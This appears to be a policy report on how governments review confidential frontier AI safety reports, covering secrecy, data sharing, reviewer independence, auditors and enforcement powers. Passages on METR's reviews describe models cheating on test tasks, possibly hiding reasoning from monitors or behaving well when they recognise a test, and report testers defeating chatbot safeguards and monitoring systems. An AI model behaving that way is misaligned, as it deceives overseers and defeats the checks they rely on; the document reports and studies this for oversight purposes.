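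This protection makes the review harder. An official who has to visit five companies cannot compare the companies' transcripts side by side or run the office's own software on them. If the room belongs to the developer, its staff may learn which pages worried the reviewer. Clearances take time and exclude many of the outside experts an office might want to consult. Such rooms are best reserved for material that could directly help an attacker, while test scores, settings and numbers of runs can be sent to the office in the ordinary way.

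### An intrusion into chemical plants' security files

The same industry groups warned that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries. Governments have failed to protect sensitive information before. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where plants with dangerous chemicals filed vulnerability assessments and security plans. A terrorist could have used these files to find a plant's weak points, so federal rules limited access to trained people with a need to know.

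In January 2024, an intruder got into the system through remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to a machine from outside, and used it several times over two days. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had taken data, but it could not rule out access to the vulnerability assessments, the security plans or the personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism. It had not collected those people's contact details, so it had to ask the plants to warn them.

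Congress failed to renew the chemical security program's legal authority in July 2023, but CISA was still storing the program's files six months later. A deletion rule like the one in Article 78 might have reduced the amount of sensitive information at risk. California and New York could adopt one by policy, for example by deleting raw transcripts after a review and keeping only the reviewer's conclusions. They would have to keep anything the attorney general might need as evidence.

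The case supports the industry's worry about security, since CISA is a cybersecurity agency and Cal OES is not. It is a weaker argument against internal-use summaries, because a one-paragraph summary that calls the risk low would be of little use to a thief. The danger grows if officials ask for the detailed evidence they need, so a state should improve its security before requesting it. Legislative staff expected Cal OES to need money for new computer systems to receive incident reports.

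The groups also quoted Bommasani and colleagues' advice that details of specific vulnerabilities "should be disclosed carefully". In that passage, Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning those who can fix a flaw before "broader disclosure". This is a reason to be careful about publishing such details, but at most a weak reason not to send them to a secure government office.

### Sharing reports between governments

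A danger that a developer reports in New York may matter just as much in Texas. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. The platform would suit DIGIT, whose parent department regulates finance. Narayan is especially concerned about models that companies use internally, because these can be more advanced than public models and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

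New York's law already gives DIGIT discretion to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate. DIGIT "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must consider them.

California could not as easily share information with New York. Its sharing clause covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention internal-use summaries, and it does not list other states as recipients. A shared platform could therefore hold New York's summaries but not California's, even though the same companies will file in both states. California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to fix this.

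Public-records laws are another obstacle. Under New York's statute, a report remains exempt from the state's own freedom-of-information law after DIGIT shares it, but New York cannot change the law of the state that receives it. Unless that state has a suitable exemption, a resident or a rival company could request the report there. DIGIT could limit sharing to states that have such an exemption and have agreed in writing not to pass the report on.

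Each extra copy of a report also gives attackers another target. If each office that stores a report has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of ten offices is breached in a given year is 18%. A platform that lets officials read a single stored copy avoids the risk added by extra copies, but one successful attack on it could expose every state's files.

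Regulators can also share sensitive information across borders. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about a serious incident in July 2026, and that Article 78(5) lets EU regulators share such information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. LawAI's article does not settle whether an office of a single US state could sign one.

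### Anonymized public reports

The public will learn about California's confidential incident reports mainly from an annual anonymized summary. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to produce it "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean at some point during 2027. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date. The law requires Cal OES to send the summary to the legislature and the governor. It does not expressly require publication, but the state's list has a space for a link.

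Cal OES does not have to mention the internal-use summaries in this report, or even say how many it received. In New York's annual report, DIGIT may add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, such as general patterns in internal use.

Anonymity is difficult in an industry with so few companies. If ten developers file reports and Cal OES writes that one of them lost control of an agent during a hacking test, reporters will probably guess which one. Reporting only that an incident occurred would protect the company, but nobody would learn anything from it. The most useful compromise is to describe how the failure happened once the developer has fixed it, without giving the date, the model or the company's size. Other developers could then check for the same weakness.

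### What secrecy costs

When a safety report is confidential, nobody outside the reviewing office can catch what its official missed or tell whether the official read the report at all. But the developer may admit more in private.

Suppose developers answer truthfully 80% of the time in confidence and 60% in public, and outside readers independently notice 40% of the dangers in a truthful public report. The table multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the chance that the official or an outsider notices the danger.

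| Official's detection rate | Confidential report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.53 |

With these invented numbers, secrecy is better only if officials notice more than about 55% of the dangers themselves. An inexperienced office therefore has more to gain from publishing than an expert one. The comparison leaves out the harm from leaked attack details. No office should publish those details, even an inexperienced one.

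A government office can get some of the benefits of both confidentiality and publication. It could require developers to publish a summary of each confidential report, which outsiders could challenge and officials could check against the full report. It could also ask a few outside experts, bound by confidentiality, to review a random sample of its decisions.

### How US aviation encourages people to report mistakes

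In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a reporting program. But pilots and air traffic controllers were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works in four steps:

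1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with their name on a separate strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the person with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip as proof that the person reported, and removes identifying details from the report.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use a report to NASA to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation. However, it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and it was the person's first in five years.

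NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume shows that many people will report their own mistakes on these terms, but not how many would have reported without the immunity, because no comparable group of pilots went without it. The number of reports also cannot show whether flying is becoming safer, since reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify most of what people write.

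The system would protect an AI company less well than it protects a pilot, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a developer's name would barely hide its identity. The system would suit individual engineers better. An engineer who mistakenly gave an agent too much access could report the error to a body with no power to punish anyone, and that body could warn every developer about that type of error. The body would have to keep the details vague, because the engineer's employer could otherwise recognize its own incident.

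### Should officials be able to use confidential reports in enforcement?

Under the current New York and California laws, incident reports can be used against the companies that file them. Neither law gives immunity for reporting. New York's law requires DIGIT to consider sending reports and summaries to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. An incident is not in itself a violation, but an honest description of the incident could prove that the company broke its own safety framework.

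This can make hiding an incident cheaper than reporting it. Suppose a California developer violates its safety framework, causes a reportable incident and expects the maximum penalty for anything officials can prove. If it reports honestly, it pays $1 million. If it hides the incident and officials find out, it pays $2 million, half for the violation and half for the failure to report. Considering only penalties, the developer does better by hiding the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the state waived the penalty for the violation in return for a prompt and honest report, the developer would save nothing by hiding.

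State penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so lawsuits and lost customers may matter more when it decides whether to report. Waiving the penalty would not stop a victim from suing. The same fears could also make reports less informative. The law requires only "a short and plain statement", and a cautious lawyer could keep it so short that officials learn almost nothing about the cause.

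There is a strong case for letting officials use the reports. Companies are legally required to report, so the state does not need to offer immunity to get the information. If reporting brought immunity, a company might report every incident to protect itself. Bommasani and colleagues expect reports of harm to give existing regulators ways to address the risks, which would be difficult if regulators had to ignore the reports. The FAA can often prove a violation without the pilot's report, using evidence such as radar. AI officials have no equivalent, and a developer's report may be the only evidence of what happened inside its own systems. A ban on using it could then amount to complete immunity.

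It would be reasonable to let officials use legally required reports when seeking penalties, and to protect information that companies volunteer. For required reports, the attorney general could announce a policy of seeking lower penalties from companies that report fully and on time, with no reduction for deliberate violations, repeated violations or concealment. Near misses mostly fall outside the legal definition of a critical safety incident, so officials will seldom learn of them unless companies volunteer the information. If the state promised not to seek penalties on the basis of a volunteered near miss, it would therefore give up few cases that it could otherwise have brought.

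At present, voluntarily reporting a near miss may be riskier for the company than filing a required report. The public-records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents, and a near miss that does not meet that definition may not qualify. The company would then have to rely on more general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, and its candid account might become public.

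## The expertise and independence of reviewers

The official who reviews a confidential safety report may be the only outsider who reads it. That official needs enough expertise to find the report's flaws and enough independence to point them out against the developer's wishes.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

A good reviewer can:

- judge whether a test was strong enough to bring out what the model can do;
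- notice that an important test is missing;
- follow a safety argument to its weakest premise;
- rerun a key result, or find someone independent who can.

Reviewers could use most of these skills on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The company argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

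METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this result proved little. The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result was consistent with a chance of 1% or 49%. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who had at first given a more worrying answer. According to METR's (2026) published summary of its original review, one of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

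Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, which assumes that a model would automate AI research before, for example, dangerous biology. Anthropic also considered only full automation, and METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

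METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. An official reviewing a model that only its developer uses would have no such public record, and would have had to tell the developer that this evidence didn't show the risk was very low.

Raising most of these objections takes patience more than advanced training, but the reviewer has to see the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared with METR privately. Rerunning a result is harder. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes running Opus 4.6 on METR's own test tasks and finding 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and its checks for cheating between the two tests. A state office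 could buy access to a released model and try something similar, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

No single reviewer can cover every danger. METR says it did not look deeply into whether AI research was a good proxy for cybersecurity or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it lacks expertise in those fields. Specialists also disagree about how much the tests can show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings in which testers ran the model. Even skilled reviewers will therefore sometimes have to report that the answer is unknown.

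### The approved plan to protect walruses

Officials can also fail at much simpler checks. In 2009 the US Minerals Management Service approved BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the animals a spill could affect, although no walruses live in the Gulf. It also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, and its link to a spill-response company led to an unrelated Japanese website.

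In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a leak that lasted 87 days. The most serious error in the spill response plan turned out to be its claim that vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked roughly 60,000 barrels a day at its worst, yet skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the oil. An expert reviewer could have asked whether anyone had ever recovered oil at close to the claimed rate in the open sea.

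The mention of walruses in BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico was harmless in itself, but even a reader with no engineering knowledge could have taken it as a sign that BP had copied text from a plan for somewhere colder. Congressional investigators later found that the plans of four other large oil companies were almost identical to BP's, and three of them also mentioned walruses. An official who had compared the plans would probably have noticed the similarities.

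It is hard to tell whether the Minerals Management Service lacked skill, time or motivation. Besides reviewing safety, the agency leased out the seabed and collected the government's oil and gas royalties, so strict reviews could delay the revenue it brought in. The government later split these jobs among separate agencies.

An AI office can guard against this kind of failure by having an official spend an afternoon checking whether a developer has copied text from the previous model's report, whether the tests it cites exist and whether the people it names as incident contacts still work there. A report that fails these checks deserves a closer look, though passing them doesn't rule out a claim as unrealistic as BP's 500,000 barrels.

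### How many people the work needs

Nobody has published a count of the hours a state office needs to review frontier AI reports. The table gives a rough estimate for one year, assuming six developers each file four internal-use summaries and publish five system cards.

| Document | Number | Hours each (assumed) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| System cards | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
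| All documents | 54 | | 2,040 |

If one employee works 1,700 hours a year, the reading takes 1.2 staff years. This leaves no time for follow-up questions, incident notices or safety frameworks.

New York's register will show how many large developers there are. Six is a plausible number for now because six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, though some of them may not meet the legal thresholds. Five system cards a year may be too few for the busiest developers. Sixty hours is also a modest allowance for reviewing each one. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a different kind of document, but it is 186 pages long. At that length, a reviewer would have about 19 minutes a page to read, check the sources and write up any concerns.

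System cards account for 88% of the hours, and neither state expressly requires officials to read them. An office that read only the confidential summaries would need about six weeks of one person's time. That is manageable, but the summaries may be too vague to reveal much.

Testing a developer's claims takes far longer than reading them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. That is two staff years, so the same assessment at six developers would take 12, ten times as long as reading their claims.

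A narrower test can take much less staff time. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI in three weeks, with a similar result. At 40 hours a week each, the OpenAI test took about 240 hours, the same as reading every summary in the estimate. An office with a small budget might learn more from one such test than from reading another four system cards.

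### The queue of chemical plants' security plans

The US chemical security program collected more documents than the government could review promptly. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began requiring plants with dangerous chemicals to assess their vulnerabilities, and high-risk plants then had to write security plans. In April 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found about 3,120 plans still awaiting review. Officials expected to review 30 to 40 a month, so the GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years, not counting the inspections to check whether plants followed their plans.

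The department was supposed to deal with the most dangerous plants first, but the GAO found that its ranking method left out important parts of the risk. The method treated every plant as equally vulnerable to attack, for example, and ignored economic damage. Such gaps matter most when reviewers are scarce, as they were here.

The department then sped up. By 2015 about 900 plans remained, and the GAO expected the department to finish them in 9 to 12 months. The original forecast was too pessimistic, but some plants had waited years for an answer.

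A similar delay would do more damage in AI. A chemical plant usually has the same tanks and fences after three years, so a late review of its security plan is still useful, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. If one official could spend half of each year on the reading estimated above, they would finish 850 of the 2,040 hours in the first year and need another 1.4 years to finish the rest at the same pace. The office would do better to drop the oldest reports and read the new ones in a deliberate order, with a few chosen at random.

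### Who reads the reports for governments

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them working on frontier models; a panel of 60 outside experts | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside technical help with AI safety | None hands-on in May 2026; legal power to demand it since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Direct, but only if developers agree |
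| California's Cal OES | One AI science adviser, with support from cybersecurity staff | Unclear | No express right in SB 53 |
| New York's DIGIT and the Binghamton center | Unclear | $55 million for the center | No express right in the RAISE Act |

The UK's institute (AISI) is the best equipped of these bodies, but it has no legal right to the reports. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since it began testing in November 2023, using methods ranging from automated question sets to expert attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. It found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For one category of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards on one model as on another released six months earlier. A reader could not have learned of this difference from two system cards that both claimed "strong safeguards".

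The EU's AI Office receives the most detailed reports, but in May 2026 it had no hands-on access to the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer. The Commission's spokesperson would not say whether it had asked for access to Mythos.

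In August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. In September, the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment, a German trade publication.

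California has started with two AI science advisers, only one of them at Cal OES, the office that receives the reports. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that advises the state, placed both in June 2026. Justin Norman is at the Department of Technology, advising on the definitions and thresholds in the state's AI safety laws, and Michael Chen is at Cal OES. CCST (2026) says Chen's work covers critical safety incidents, cyber defense and the risks of developers' internal use of their models, and he says he will work with developers to review their assessments of those risks. He is well qualified, having advised developers on their safety frameworks at METR and helped review a developer's report on sabotage by AI agents. But he also has to coordinate with other agencies and researchers and help write response plans, and he is studying part-time for a doctorate.

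CCST formally employs Chen, an arrangement it says ensures an independent scientific perspective. This also helped the state find a specialist quickly. But the state could lose its knowledge when he leaves, and Cal OES will have to start again if it has not trained permanent staff before his placement ends.

New York is dividing the work between DIGIT and a research center at Binghamton University, which will also run its own evaluations of advanced AI systems. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital. A university can employ specialists in several fields, so it may be a better source of expertise than a single adviser. DIGIT will still need people who understand the center's findings and can decide what to do about them.

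METR, a private evaluator, has raised more money than the Binghamton center. It announced in August 2026 that it had received around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Governments that want to employ the same specialists will have to compete with both METR and the developers.

### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

METR's first formal review of an Anthropic risk report shows in unusual detail what expert readers can achieve. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report made three main claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous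 goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private evidence METR saw, which included the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic and samples of data from the company's safety tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its own judgment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to quietly perform worse on dangerous tasks.

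The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that training penalizes for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down and still act on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its first answer may well have been sincere, so a reviewer who looked only for lies would have missed the error.

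METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that a model with a hidden motive would have to plan its deception in writing, where monitors could see it. METR replied that a model might learn to deceive almost by instinct, without a written plan. It might also recognize a test without mentioning it, and behave well for that reason. METR therefore considered Anthropic's behavioral tests weaker evidence than the company claimed. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning a future model's training data.

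An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, a few of which were new. METR agreed in the end that the risk of sabotage was low.

The review also shows the limits of expert reading. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model. To check the company's checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by publication. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A government with legal powers could do better, because a company that misleads an official risks a penalty.

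METR's review also came too late to affect the models' release. METR received the draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October, when customers were already using the models. However, METR had urged Anthropic to avoid putting unnecessary pressure on a model's reasoning, and the company suggested steps toward this for future models.

### What later reviews added

METR continued this work in February and March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It asked more than two dozen questions and published its review within a month. Anthropic's revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. In its answers, Anthropic also disclosed facts missing from its report. For example, an automatic scan of the model's training tasks for bad incentives had failed on 4% of them, though staff then did a basic check of those by hand. METR recommended extending the monitoring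 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all.

In its summary, METR (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and again relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without incident. This was the third review in which METR accepted the company's main conclusion while criticizing the evidence for it. Perhaps Anthropic was right each time, but an outsider can't rule out that METR has become reluctant to disagree with a company it works with closely. It would help if a second reviewer examined the same evidence without seeing METR's conclusion.

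The August 2026 Risk Report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published reviews of the first two subjects in October and November. Its list of publications includes no review of chemical and biological weapons, on which it lacks expertise. Anthropic uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for limited reviews. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators at SecureBio's level need Anthropic's approval before they publish, while METR does not. SecureBio, the specialist in biological weapons, is therefore less free than METR to warn the public.

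For its November review, METR interviewed employees and analyzed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could not have made this estimate themselves, because it depended on scores for unreleased models, and they cannot fully check it either. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to verify.

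### Pay, access and future jobs

A reviewer may depend on a developer for money, for access to its models and staff, or for a future job. METR has largely avoided financial dependence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. This creates much less dependence than a fee would, but an evaluator could lose a useful tool if it fell out with a developer.

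Accenture has much closer ties to the company it will evaluate. Anthropic chose the consulting firm as its first "embedded" evaluator, which will work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic lists economic independence among the conditions an evaluator should meet, and it is difficult to see how Accenture meets it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

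Access may be harder for a nonprofit reviewer to replace than money, since it can look for another donor but only the developer can open its own records. In early 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews, though it did not do so. By October it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under that arrangement Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

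OpenAI has set tighter terms for Apollo. Apollo may publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm a point.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. If former colleagues are now afraid to speak, as one of the two says, reviewers will learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the firings.

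The prospect of a job with a developer can compromise government reviewers too. The field is small, and the people best able to review a developer's report have often worked with that developer or may want to work there later. A state could bar reviewers from joining a company for a year or two after they review its reports. This would protect their judgment but put off some applicants, which would be a serious problem for an office with only one specialist. The state could start with a less restrictive rule that reviewers disclose job talks with a company and step aside from its reports.

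### Auditors from outside the government

A state that cannot hire enough specialists can rely on private ones. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will need access to records more than deep knowledge of AI, because they will only check whether a company followed its own framework.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 concerns a registry in which AI auditors enroll. Senate Bill 813 concerns *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that the state recognizes to check a developer's models or claims. CalMatters reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has accelerated laws to create an auditor registry and set standards for auditors. The state can use a registry to identify auditors, but it needs the standards to judge whether they are competent.

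An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That would have made certification valuable, giving developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Competition among certifiers improves quality only if the state can tell good certification from bad, so the state must keep some expertise of its own.

In November 2026 a panel of four experts convened by Newsom made stronger proposals. The state would license verification organizations and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The panel also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with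 them.

There is good evidence for assigning auditors, although it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, polluting plants had to commission regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

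Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would have achieved alone.

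The same reform would be harder to copy in AI. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model could hide a dangerous goal. Very few organizations are qualified, and a random choice might send METR to assess a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. California could choose at random from the organizations qualified in each subject, and have a second organization repeat part of the work in a sample of cases.

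The California panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would make auditing more expensive. A charge on each large developer's revenue could raise the same money without discouraging audits. The state could also use such a charge to pay the auditors it assigns, so that they would not rely on the companies they review for payment.

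## What a government can do with what it learns

When a skilled, independent reviewer finds a serious danger in a report, the government still has to respond. To do so it needs legal power, speed, staff and political backing, which together make up its *capacity to act*. A government that lacks any one of these can fail to deal with the danger.

### Four ways to fail

In spring 2026, investigators from the GAO, Congress's auditor, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators got around the safeguards and obtained from each one usable information for planning an attack in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. It had no legal power to make any of the companies fix a safeguard. It could only report its findings,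 and the public did not see the report until November.

Delay has held back the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022 so that the government would learn of serious cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

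The institute also examines a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the center had too few staff, models would be released before it finished evaluating them. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

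CAISI has also lacked steady political backing. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center stopped publishing its research. The government has since renamed it CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. Reporting to the White House wouldn't make the reviewers less skilled, but they might lose the freedom to publish a warning.

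### The range of responses

A government can respond to a worrying report in seven main ways. The table lists them from mildest to strongest and shows who held each power in December 2026. It leaves out laws that apply to all companies, under which an attorney general may be able to ask a court for an injunction.

| Response | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | US federal government |
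|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Yes, with fines for wrong answers (Article 91) | Can ask, but has no express power to demand | Can require more information after an incident, by making a rule | Can ask |
| Warn other bodies | Yes, under confidentiality rules | Yes, about incidents and employees' reports | Yes, about incidents and internal-use summaries | Yes, case by case |
| Test the model | Yes, even if the developer objects (Article 92) | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
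| Require a fix | Yes (Article 93) | No | No | No general power |
| Fine the developer | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No fine specific to frontier AI |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Yes (Article 93) | No | No | Partly, through export controls |
| Order an emergency stop | No separate procedure in Articles 91 to 93 | Proposed | No | No dedicated power |

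The EU has the strongest formal powers. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (the AI Act's term for severe risks from the most capable models), the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Before any of this, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. These powers concern models on the EU market, so the Commission could not use a withdrawal order to stop an American company from running a dangerous model inside its own offices.

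For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million in California and $3 million in New York. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in those amounts in about 26 and 79 minutes, though penalties for multiple violations can add up. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents in both states, but the attorneys general can seek these penalties only from large developers.

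New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that hiring was underway. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the state's oversight, which should make its budget more secure than one the legislature can cut in any year.

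The federal government can make voluntary requests or impose drastic restrictions, but it has few powers in between. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to share certain models with the government up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) notes that the order calls this a voluntary framework. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone.

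*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, similarly writes in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a release. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until they had a safety standard.

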